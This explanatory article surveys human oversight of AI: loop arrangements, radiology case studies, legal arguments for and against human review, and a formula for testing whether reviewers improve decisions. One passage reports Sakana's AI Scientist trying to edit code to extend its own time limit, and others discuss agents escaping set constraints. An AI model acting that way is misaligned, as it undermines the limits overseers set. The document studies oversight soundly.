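# Human oversight of AI: what overseers need, and where oversight can be dropped

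## What human oversight of AI means

In human oversight of AI, people assigned by an organisation, called overseers, watch an AI system in use and step in when it goes wrong. The law increasingly requires this. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of every "high-risk system", meaning an AI system used for a purpose that the Act lists as a serious risk to health, safety or rights.

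The statute leaves open much of what an overseer should do. In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers spent a week on that question at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises the talks. The working definition that grew out of the meeting appears in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law gives them reason to. Often several people share the work, sometimes across organisations. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

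This definition excludes a nurse who happens to notice an odd result, because nobody gave her the job of overseeing or trained her for it. It also excludes someone who can watch but has no power to change anything. The last part is the most demanding because it makes oversight depend on results, so a hospital cannot show that it has oversight by pointing to a name on an organisation chart. How much harm reduction is "sufficient" remains vague. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) ask for a "substantial" reduction instead, but admit that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Some definitions are narrower. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on real-time oversight, on the grounds that this is a person's last chance to stop an output before it takes effect.

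### In, on and over the loop

Gaube and colleagues discuss in detail the example of software that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The software marks suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves worrying scans up the queue. A hospital could involve a human in its use in at least three ways.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist looks at every scan and the software's marks, and no report goes out until she signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The software might alert the stroke team directly while a radiologist follows the alerts on a screen and cancels the bad ones. With a human over the loop, a person sets limits and reviews overall results, not single decisions. The hospital might let the software report clearly normal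 scans on its own and have a person check the results every month.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers that last arrangement for chest X-rays in the United Kingdom. It notes that the usual audits of discrepancies disappear once radiologists no longer take part in the reporting. One remedy it suggests is for radiologists to report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classed as normal.

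Baum and Laux offer a more useful test than the prepositions, which is what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate, and so in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch, and so on the loop. When the radiologist is called away to another patient, a system that waits for approval holds the report, while a system that allows a short time for a veto sends it out, even though the two systems can look similar.

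Baum and Laux conclude that being in the loop does not by itself make a person an overseer. Someone who clicks "approve" on every scan without looking is a component of the process, and oversight means being able to correct the process from outside. A radiologist can both read scans and notice when the software starts to go wrong, though Baum and Laux warn that reading the scans may take away some of the distance she needs to oversee the process. Approving each output is ordinarily counted as a form of oversight, and that usage is probably too settled to give up. Their warning still applies under that usage, because an approval step guarantees nothing by itself.

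The terms also vary in other ways. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), uses "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisory role that many writers would call "human-on-the-loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following Baum and Laux, counts periodic review as a delayed kind of on-the-loop oversight, which others would call "over-the-loop". Anyone comparing two policies should look at what each allows the person to stop, and when.

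Each form of oversight has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but the slowest service, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop monitoring keeps the service fast but depends on vigilance, which fades over time. Over-the-loop review works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. In the head scan example, a missed bleed would come to light at the next audit, too late to help that patient.

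### Who watches what

A radiologist at her screen can catch a wrong output for one patient. She is badly placed to notice that the software has been missing more bleeds since the hospital bought a new scanner, because no single case shows it. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate three layers of oversight, and for head scans they assign the work roughly like this:

| Layer | Who | What they watch | When | What they can do |
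|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | The software's marks and scores for one patient, against the image and the patient's history | Continuously, during clinical work | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Order retraining, narrow the software's use, suspend it |
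| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, departures from the approved use | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Mandate changes, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

Overriding an output means replacing it with another decision. The layers depend on one another. For example, a radiologist who keeps seeing the software mistake calcium deposits for blood can override it for each patient, but she has to tell someone in the systemic layer for the mistakes to stop.

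A scheme across 67 Moscow hospitals is an example of the systemic layer in practice. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, describe how experts re-examined 80 randomly chosen head scans a month for each software product in use. Between April 2022 and December 2024, the products processed 439,542 scans and the experts checked 3,409, less than one in a hundred. The sample was still large enough to suggest that one product was raising fewer false alarms over time.

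This kind of monitoring seems to be uncommon. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that AI tools in radiology commonly run unmonitored after deployment. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose team at the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into clinical practice since 2019, report in *State of the AI* that they found few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring. If this is generally true, many hospitals are leaving oversight entirely to the radiologist using the tool.

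### Three goals

"Reducing harm" can mean several things, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals that ask progressively more of the overseer.

The least demanding form of oversight is handover, in which the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads a scan unaided if it never reaches the server or is blurred because the patient moved. To do this, she needs to know that the software can't read the scan. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will alert the user. It may register high uncertainty and continue anyway, unless its designers built in a way to defer to a person.

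Error detection is harder because the system appears to be working normally and the overseer has to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The best product found 159 of the bleeds, missed 17 and raised 39 false alarms. The false alarms are easier to catch because radiologists have a reason to look again at a flagged scan. The 17 missed bleeds were among the 3,704 scans the software did not flag, about one in 218, so a radiologist who checks only flagged scans will not find them.

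The most ambitious goal is synergy, where human and machine together do better than either would alone. In the Stockholm study, the first reader, usually a radiologist in training, found 86.4% of the bleeds and the best software found 90.3%. Järlevi and colleagues combined the two sets of results afterwards and calculated that the reader and software together would have found 96.0%. This figure is better read as a ceiling, because it assumes that the radiologist would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one. The hospital's existing practice of having a second radiologist read each scan already reached 95.5%. The gain also depends on the software. The other two products found only 61% and 64% of the bleeds, and adding either one to the first reader would have raised the share found to only 89.8% or 88.1%.

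In the Moscow study, which observed real use, radiologists who had the software's results available found 98.9% of bleeds and raised 4 false alarms, while the software alone found 95.9% and raised 293. The software had flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. They could have seen those flags but were not required to look, so some of the possible benefit was lost. The study also had no group of radiologists working without the software, so its results don't show whether the combination beat radiologists alone. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, with 682 patients, reports better results for junior radiologists and AI combined than for either alone, so synergy is possible in this task. The EDPS is still right to list the belief that human and machine simply work better together among its false assumptions about oversight. A deployer (the organisation that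 uses the system) that counts on this benefit should have figures for the person, the machine and the pair.

### An older problem

Process plants and flight decks were automated decades before overseeing AI became a concern. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation affected the people who stayed on to supervise it. In Bainbridge's account, the designer thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, monitor the automatic system, and take over if it fails.

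Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who was once an expert but has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process swing above and below its target. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. (Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.) Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs more skill than on an average day.

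Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A deeper difficulty is that the engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so it is unclear by what standard the operator could judge them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

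How far this applies to the head scans depends on the form of oversight. A radiologist in the loop practises her skill every day, and a scan, unlike a chemical reactor, does not change while she reads it. If she were over the loop, Bainbridge's description would start to fit, because she would read few scans, most of them unremarkable, and would have to be at her sharpest for the rare one that the software got wrong.

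### Agents that carry out long tasks

AI agents use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by choosing tools, editing files or sending messages, and they strain all of these arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why. An agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. It asks for permission so often that people stop reading what they approve. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The paper extends Bainbridge's argument to conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Part of the evidence comes from essay writing with chatbots and from developers' accounts of their own work, so the size of the effect in people who supervise agents is still uncertain.

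Coding agents do ask for approval of each action on a long task, and many people give it, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* seems to go a little too far in calling such approval impossible by construction. But people give it less as they gain experience. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied millions of interactions with its models. According to its summary, as reposted by CFA UK, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the longest unsupervised runs had passed forty minutes by early 2026, and that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. These users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Digital Watch takes the interruptions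 as a sign of sharper judgment about when to step in, but users may also interrupt more just because they have no other way to object once they stop approving each action.

When an agent works too fast even for that, a person can still set limits in advance, such as which files it may touch. Baum and Laux compare this with a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for the driver to correct, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They count this as oversight only if somebody can see how the limits work out and revise them, since limits that nobody can revisit are merely part of the design.

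### What oversight asks of the overseer

All of these forms of oversight require the overseer to be informed and to judge independently. She has to know about the case at hand and how the system tends to fail, so the AI Act requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence and training. The familiar threat to independent judgment is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Baum and Laux describe a subtler threat. A doctor who has worked for years with a system that warns of danger in intensive care may come to assess danger as the system does. She can still override it, but the system has helped form the judgment she uses to decide whether to do so.

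Finally, the overseer has to be responsible, which involves more than taking the blame. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective only with enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and the right intentions for the role. They added that someone with that control and knowledge is morally responsible for what happens. Someone without them can take the blame without being responsible, as when a radiologist is blamed for a missed bleed because she signed the report, though her shift left her no time to look at the images.

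## Whether to keep, qualify or remove human oversight

A hospital with good software for reading head scans might reasonably ask why it still needs a radiologist to check the results. Some writers answer that a person should always be in charge of important decisions. Others would keep human oversight only where there is evidence that it helps. A few think that the machine should decide wherever it makes fewer mistakes, and that people should have a right to a good machine rather than to a human. Most of this debate concerns governments, which can jail people or stop their benefits, but the arguments largely apply to companies and hospitals too.

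### Keeping a person in charge

The case for keeping human oversight combines three independent claims: people catch errors that machines miss, a person can answer for a decision, and anyone whose life a decision changes deserves a hearing.

Two cases illustrate the claim about errors. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when somebody looked into the result. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a much larger failure. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their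 wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The state eventually agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

The reviewers seem to have helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. But 44 of every 100 accusations were still wrong, which is a terrible error rate, so the example also shows that reviewers may be able to correct only a few of a bad system's mistakes.

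Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths a developer wrote, picks which tools to use, decides whether to carry on with another step, and finally writes and runs new code. As people give up control, errors can build up over more steps, and an agent with access to more systems can leak more data or spend more money. An agent that writes its own code can also create processes that no existing guardrail covers. Mitchell and her colleagues see no clear benefit at the top level to offset these risks, and conclude that nobody should build such agents, though they accept agents that leave people some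 control. They cite a Cold War false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Risk plausibly grows as people hand over control. It is less clear that the risk outweighs the benefits, because the paper lists benefits and harms without measuring either, and it says that efficiency and helpfulness can grow with autonomy too. The line it draws is also hard to apply, because its table and its text differ. The table puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top level, which would rule out the coding agents that many programmers now use every day. The text describes agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints", which would rule out only those that escape the limits people set. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it depends on those limits holding.

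The accountability claim is that you can ask a human decision-maker for her reasons and, if she was careless, discipline or sue her. Crootof and colleagues mention the fear that officials will otherwise hand hard decisions to algorithms to avoid blame. They also mention the more cynical possibility that the organisation keeps the human so that she can be blamed.

The claim about a hearing has had the most influence on the law. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions (those with no meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Crootof and colleagues collect the arguments for such a right. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, for example, reads European law as reflecting a worry that someone's "data shadow", the picture of them in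 the records, will replace the actual person. The argument is roughly that respecting people means treating them as able to explain themselves, and an automated decision treats them only as a set of data, so respect requires a human to make the decision when it matters enough.

This argument has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a human decision is more respectful just because a human made it. In the weak form, human involvement matters because of what the person does, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting people contest the result. Crootof and colleagues suggest that the weak form is more palatable, and I think most readers will agree.

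 It has a price, though. If the human matters because she listens, then a human who does not listen adds nothing.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Algorithms also give more weight to whatever can be quantified, which can change what the decision is about. Yet Solove and Matsumi concede that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

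### Keeping a person only where it works

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and examined the role they give humans. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm gives its result, which excludes audits and committees. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion and may override the algorithm. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it, but suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh other information.

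Green argues that people mostly cannot do these things. An organization can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people override the right cases, and the evidence suggests that they often trust tools too much or override them in the wrong cases. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but they tend to detain people whom the tool would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm's output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong.

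Some of the evidence favors oversight, such as Green's report that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. All of the evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, and much of it concerns risk scores. It supports doubting any particular overseer until someone has tested her, but not concluding that oversight fails.

Green's other complaint is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so judges have no reason to consult it if it may not change any.

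Human oversight also affects who is held accountable. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The vendors blamed the people using their product. In Green's view, the people who bought the system were more responsible than the officers who used it, and a policy that relies on the officers' judgment hides this.

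Green does not conclude that governments should drop oversight and let algorithms run alone. Instead, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

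| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

If the plan combines a human with an algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with ordinary people, because such experiments are quick and cheap, then with the officials who would do the job, and continuing to monitor it once it is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the City Council approves it.

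The best reply to Green is that he puts the burden of proof only on those who want to use an algorithm. When evidence is missing, the default is usually for a human to decide alone, and nobody has to show that unaided humans decide well. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. If that holds for a particular decision, every month spent on justification and review also harms people. The reply is weaker where a bad algorithm could do serious harm that is hard to reverse, because a flawed system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, as MIDAS did.

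### Why adding a human may not add her strengths

Many of the policies that Green criticises are based on the reasoning that machines are fast and consistent while people are flexible and understand context, so pairing the two should combine their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up an early list in 1951, for air traffic control.

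Lists of what people and machines each do well contain some truth, but these strengths don't simply add up when the two share a job. As Bainbridge found in process plants, giving part of a job to a machine changes the person's remaining work and often makes it harder. The combination can then have the weaknesses of both. For example, a slow reviewer can delay a fast system and also make its decisions less consistent.

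A 2017 collision shows how more human control can make things worse. The captain of an American destroyer, the USS John McCain, did not trust its error-prone new navigation system, so he used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. During one such mix-up the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system.

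Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the human and machine as one system, and to say what the human is there for. They list nine possible purposes, among them correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, showing respect, bearing responsibility, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Several of these are unrelated to accuracy. For example, a person whose purpose is to slow down a system that issues fines may be doing what the lawmaker wanted even if she lowers its output and adds a few errors. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether she is succeeding.

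They take no position on which decisions a machine should make, partly, they say, because they cannot agree. Their argument does not show that combining people and machines is a bad idea. The Stockholm study of head scans pointed to a possible gain from doing so, but it is a mistake to assume such a gain without checking for it.

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents will always need human oversight, because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and something can go wrong at each step. They give the example of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Passi and Singh say a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. They also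 warn that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent. They propose that the companies that build and deploy agents share the work of oversight, and so say more than Mitchell and colleagues do about what "some human control" would have to involve.

### Letting the better predictor decide

The idea that a formula might decide better than an expert is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared experts' predictions about people with those made by fixed rules. A rule might add up points to predict whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. About twenty studies had compared the two methods by then, and the rules did as well as the experts or better in every one.

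Later research supported this result, but in a weaker form. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were close. Even then, the formula tends to be the better choice because it costs less and is more consistent.

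An official who ignores group statistics when deciding about individuals will be wrong more often over many cases, unless she knows something better. An old objection is that these statistics describe only the group. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fatal error to reason from the fact that 80% of some group reoffend to a claim about one particular young man. The young man may be quite unlike the others, but a court still has to decide about him, and the 80% may be the best information it has.

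Sometimes an overseer knows a relevant fact that the model leaves out. Meehl's example is a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg would disregard the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is decisive. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one should adjust the estimate.

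The exception is narrow. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is almost certain. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner seems sincere has neither quality. Experts who can override a formula whenever they like tend to find too many exceptions, and so lose the benefit of the real ones. This suggests a fairly usable rule that overseers should override a system when they know a specific, checkable fact that it did not have and that clearly matters, and should be suspicious of a general sense that a case is different.

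In a paper that followed the book, Meehl, who also worked as a psychotherapist, wrote that clinicians have "unique, practically unduplicable powers" because they are human like their clients. But he did not think those powers would show in plain prediction.

Huq turns this kind of evidence into a legal argument, which has roughly these premises:

1. Where there are plenty of past cases to learn from, a machine will often make fewer mistakes overall than people do.
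2. None of the usual reasons for wanting a human is strong enough to support a general right to one.
3. Many of the machines that governments now use are badly flawed, but so are the humans who would replace them.

He tentatively concludes that people should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". By this he means at least that the tool does not rely on flawed data and meets the normal standards of its industry. He says more work is needed on what due process, privacy and equality would require of it.

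Huq mainly argues that the usual reasons for keeping human oversight fail. One of those reasons is people's interest in participating. American law protects a defendant's right to take part in a trial, but defendants normally exercise it by choosing a lawyer to speak for them, so Huq doubts that the law values personal involvement for its own sake.

Huq discusses individual treatment using a philosopher's example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees a blue screen has a kind of evidence that someone who only knows the statistic lacks, because what she sees depends on what the screen is actually doing. This difference matters if the law is meant to deter people, since punishing someone on statistics alone gives him no reason to behave better. But Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that governments mostly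 use these tools to predict the future rather than to establish what somebody did.

He takes automation bias and the growing power of data owners more seriously, but doubts that an individual right would help much with either. Frequent audits might do more to reduce the bias, and scattered individuals are poorly placed to curb the data owners' power by each demanding a human.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay by Huq for a general audience, extends this to appeals. If it is mainly wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades, human reviewers may wrongly raise some of them, increasing the total number of errors. Huq would therefore focus review on the tool's overall performance. Crootof and colleagues know of no law that bans humans from the loop, but they cite a scholar who goes further than Huq and proposes such bans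 for cases where a person would only add error or bias.

Huq's right covers welfare, hiring, and the predictions involved in bail and sentencing. It excludes decisions with too little data, decisions where nobody can say what to measure, and decisions with an ethical element, which rules out much of what courts do. A bail hearing involves both a prediction and an ethical judgment, because the judge also has to weigh a person's liberty against the safety of others. If the ethical part has to stay with a human, the machine supplies a number and the judge decides, which brings back all the problems that Green describes. Huq's argument is strongest for decisions that are purely predictions. Green largely agrees about those, since in the table above they go mainly to a trustworthy algorithm, with a warning that too much human involvement could make them worse.

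The best reply in favor of human oversight is the case of Catherine Taylor, whom a background check confused with someone else. An audit might have shown that the check was right about nearly everyone, but she would still have had no housing assistance and no way to report the mistake. The right Huq proposes could perhaps include a quick way to correct the data, but a person would still have to read what she wrote.

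### What data could settle, and what it could not

Much of the disagreement is about facts that could be measured, such as whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person, whether the two together do better than either alone, whether overseers mostly override the right cases, and whether appeals remove more errors than they add. The answers will differ from place to place. London's police deferred too much and American judges overrode too freely, so a hospital could not infer from either finding what its own radiologists do.

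However, comparing total mistakes assumes that every mistake is equally bad, and data can't show how much worse one kind is than another. Imagine a benefits office with 1,000 claims. On its own, the software wrongly accuses 10 people and misses 20 frauds, for 30 mistakes in all. With a reviewer, the office wrongly accuses 4 people and misses 30 frauds, for 34. If all mistakes count equally, the software alone does better. But if a wrongful accusation is three times as bad as a missed fraud, the weighted total is 50 for the software alone and 42 with a reviewer, so the reviewer is worth having.

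Fairness between groups raises the same difficulty. Huq notes that bail tools cannot equalize all the common measures of wrongful flags across groups at once, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

What people deserve from those who decide about them is more clearly a question of value. Surveys can show what people want. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data had come from mattered far more to them. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the public's preference for humans may in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. That may well happen, but if people deserve a human hearing, getting used to going without one would not change that. Huq is not convinced that a state must involve people personally in its decisions to be legitimate,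 but he concedes that he cannot refute someone who starts from that premise.

One compromise, found in many of the laws in Green's survey, is to let the machine decide and have a human review the decision if someone objects. This keeps the machine's accuracy in the cases that nobody disputes. Green argues that it leaves the work to people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know that they can object or have the means to do so. An organisation that keeps a human reviewer to give people a hearing therefore has to check whether they can reach her in time and whether she can change the result, as well as how often she makes mistakes. Michigan's system would have failed these checks even if its accusations had been accurate, because it put its questions where people often did not look and treated a failure to reply as an answer.

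## Measuring whether a human reviewer improves decisions

A reviewer changes a system's decision only when she overrides it, so she improves accuracy if her overrides correct more mistakes than they create. An organisation can work out whether they do from three numbers, though some take effort to obtain.

### The override test

For a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, accuracy (*p*) is the share of answers that are right. The reviewer's detection rate (*d*) is the share of wrong answers that she overrides, and her false override rate (*f*) is the share of right answers that she overrides. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it, and overriding a right answer always introduces an error.

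The system gets a share 1 − *p* of cases wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *d* of those. It gets a share *p* right, and she spoils a share *f* of those. Her effect on accuracy is therefore

(1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*

which is positive only if

*d* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If the system gets nine cases right for each one it gets wrong, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

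Take a reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, which is a ratio of 12, and give her 1,000 cases:

| System's accuracy | Wrong outputs she fixes | Right outputs she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 91.5% |
| 98% | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 94.3% |

She is equally skilled in both rows, but the better system leaves her fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. She breaks even when the system is right about 92% of the time. A reviewer who was useful when a hospital bought its software could therefore start to do harm after an update makes the software more accurate, even if she works the same way as before.

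Whether a reviewer helps can also differ between the outputs of a single system. The best product in the Stockholm study of head scans flagged 198 scans and was right about 159 of them, or roughly four right flags for every false alarm. A reviewer with a ratio of 12 would easily improve on that. But of the 3,704 scans it did not flag, 3,687 were clear and 17 showed a bleed, so a radiologist checking those would need a ratio of about 217 to break even. Experts may reach that ratio, since the radiologists in the Moscow study raised only 4 false alarms, which suggests that they overrode far fewer than 5% of the clear scans.

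For the same reason, the calculation should be done separately for different kinds of case. Suppose that 15 of the 20 mistakes in the second row of the table fall among 100 unusual cases. If the reviewer checks only those 100, she fixes 9 mistakes and spoils about 4 right answers, so she now improves the results, and in a tenth of the time. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study a related arrangement, in which a person looks at what she can see of a case and hands it to the machine, without reviewing the result, if the machine does better on cases that look like that to her. They show that the machine with the best overall accuracy may not be the best one to work with. For example, being good at business trips doesn't make a flight-booking tool more useful if its users always book those trips themselves.

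Where there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can notice that a diagnosis is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. The detection rate in the formula should then count only overrides that end in the right answer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows how much correcting errors can matter. It simulates a scheme in which AI flags suspect payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and reviewers correct them. When the simulated reviewers fixed 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, and when they fixed all of them, 21 did. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% had the same effect. The rates are assumed, but the results suggest that an agency shouldn't put all its effort into improving the software.

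### Adding costs

The test so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let *M* be the cost of a mistake that the reviewer fails to catch and *W* the cost of a wrong override. Review then pays if

(1 − *p*)*d* × *M* > *pf* × *W*

With the 98% accurate system, the reviewer fixes 12 mistakes but makes 49 right answers wrong, so review does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong override. That seems likely for head scans, since a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm usually means another doctor looks at the scan. It is much less obvious for a reviewer who decides whether to stop somebody's benefits.

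The reviewer's time also costs money. Suppose each review takes three minutes and an hour of her time costs €40, so that 1,000 reviews cost €2,000. If a wrong override costs €50, the 49 spoiled cases add €2,450. To break even, the 12 corrections have to save €4,450, or about €370 each. A missed error therefore has to cost more than seven times as much as a wrong override, compared with about four times when the reviewer's time is left out.

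One might object that a sensible reviewer would not keep overriding 5% of right outputs once the system had become so accurate. That is true, and signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise, shows how she should adjust. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the rule. If right decisions bring no extra reward of their own, it comes to this: override only when the evidence is at least

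*p* / (1 − *p*) × *W* / *M*

times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. With 98% accuracy and equal costs, that is 49 times. If a missed error costs four times as much as a wrong override, it drops to about 12.

A reviewer who followed this rule would not make decisions worse on average, because she could always leave every output unchanged. But she would have to know how accurate the system is and judge correctly how strong her own evidence is. So if a reviewer fails the override test, her employer can try telling her the system's accuracy, or asking her to name a specific fact behind each override, before deciding to do without her.

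### What experiments have found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human reviewers. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary.

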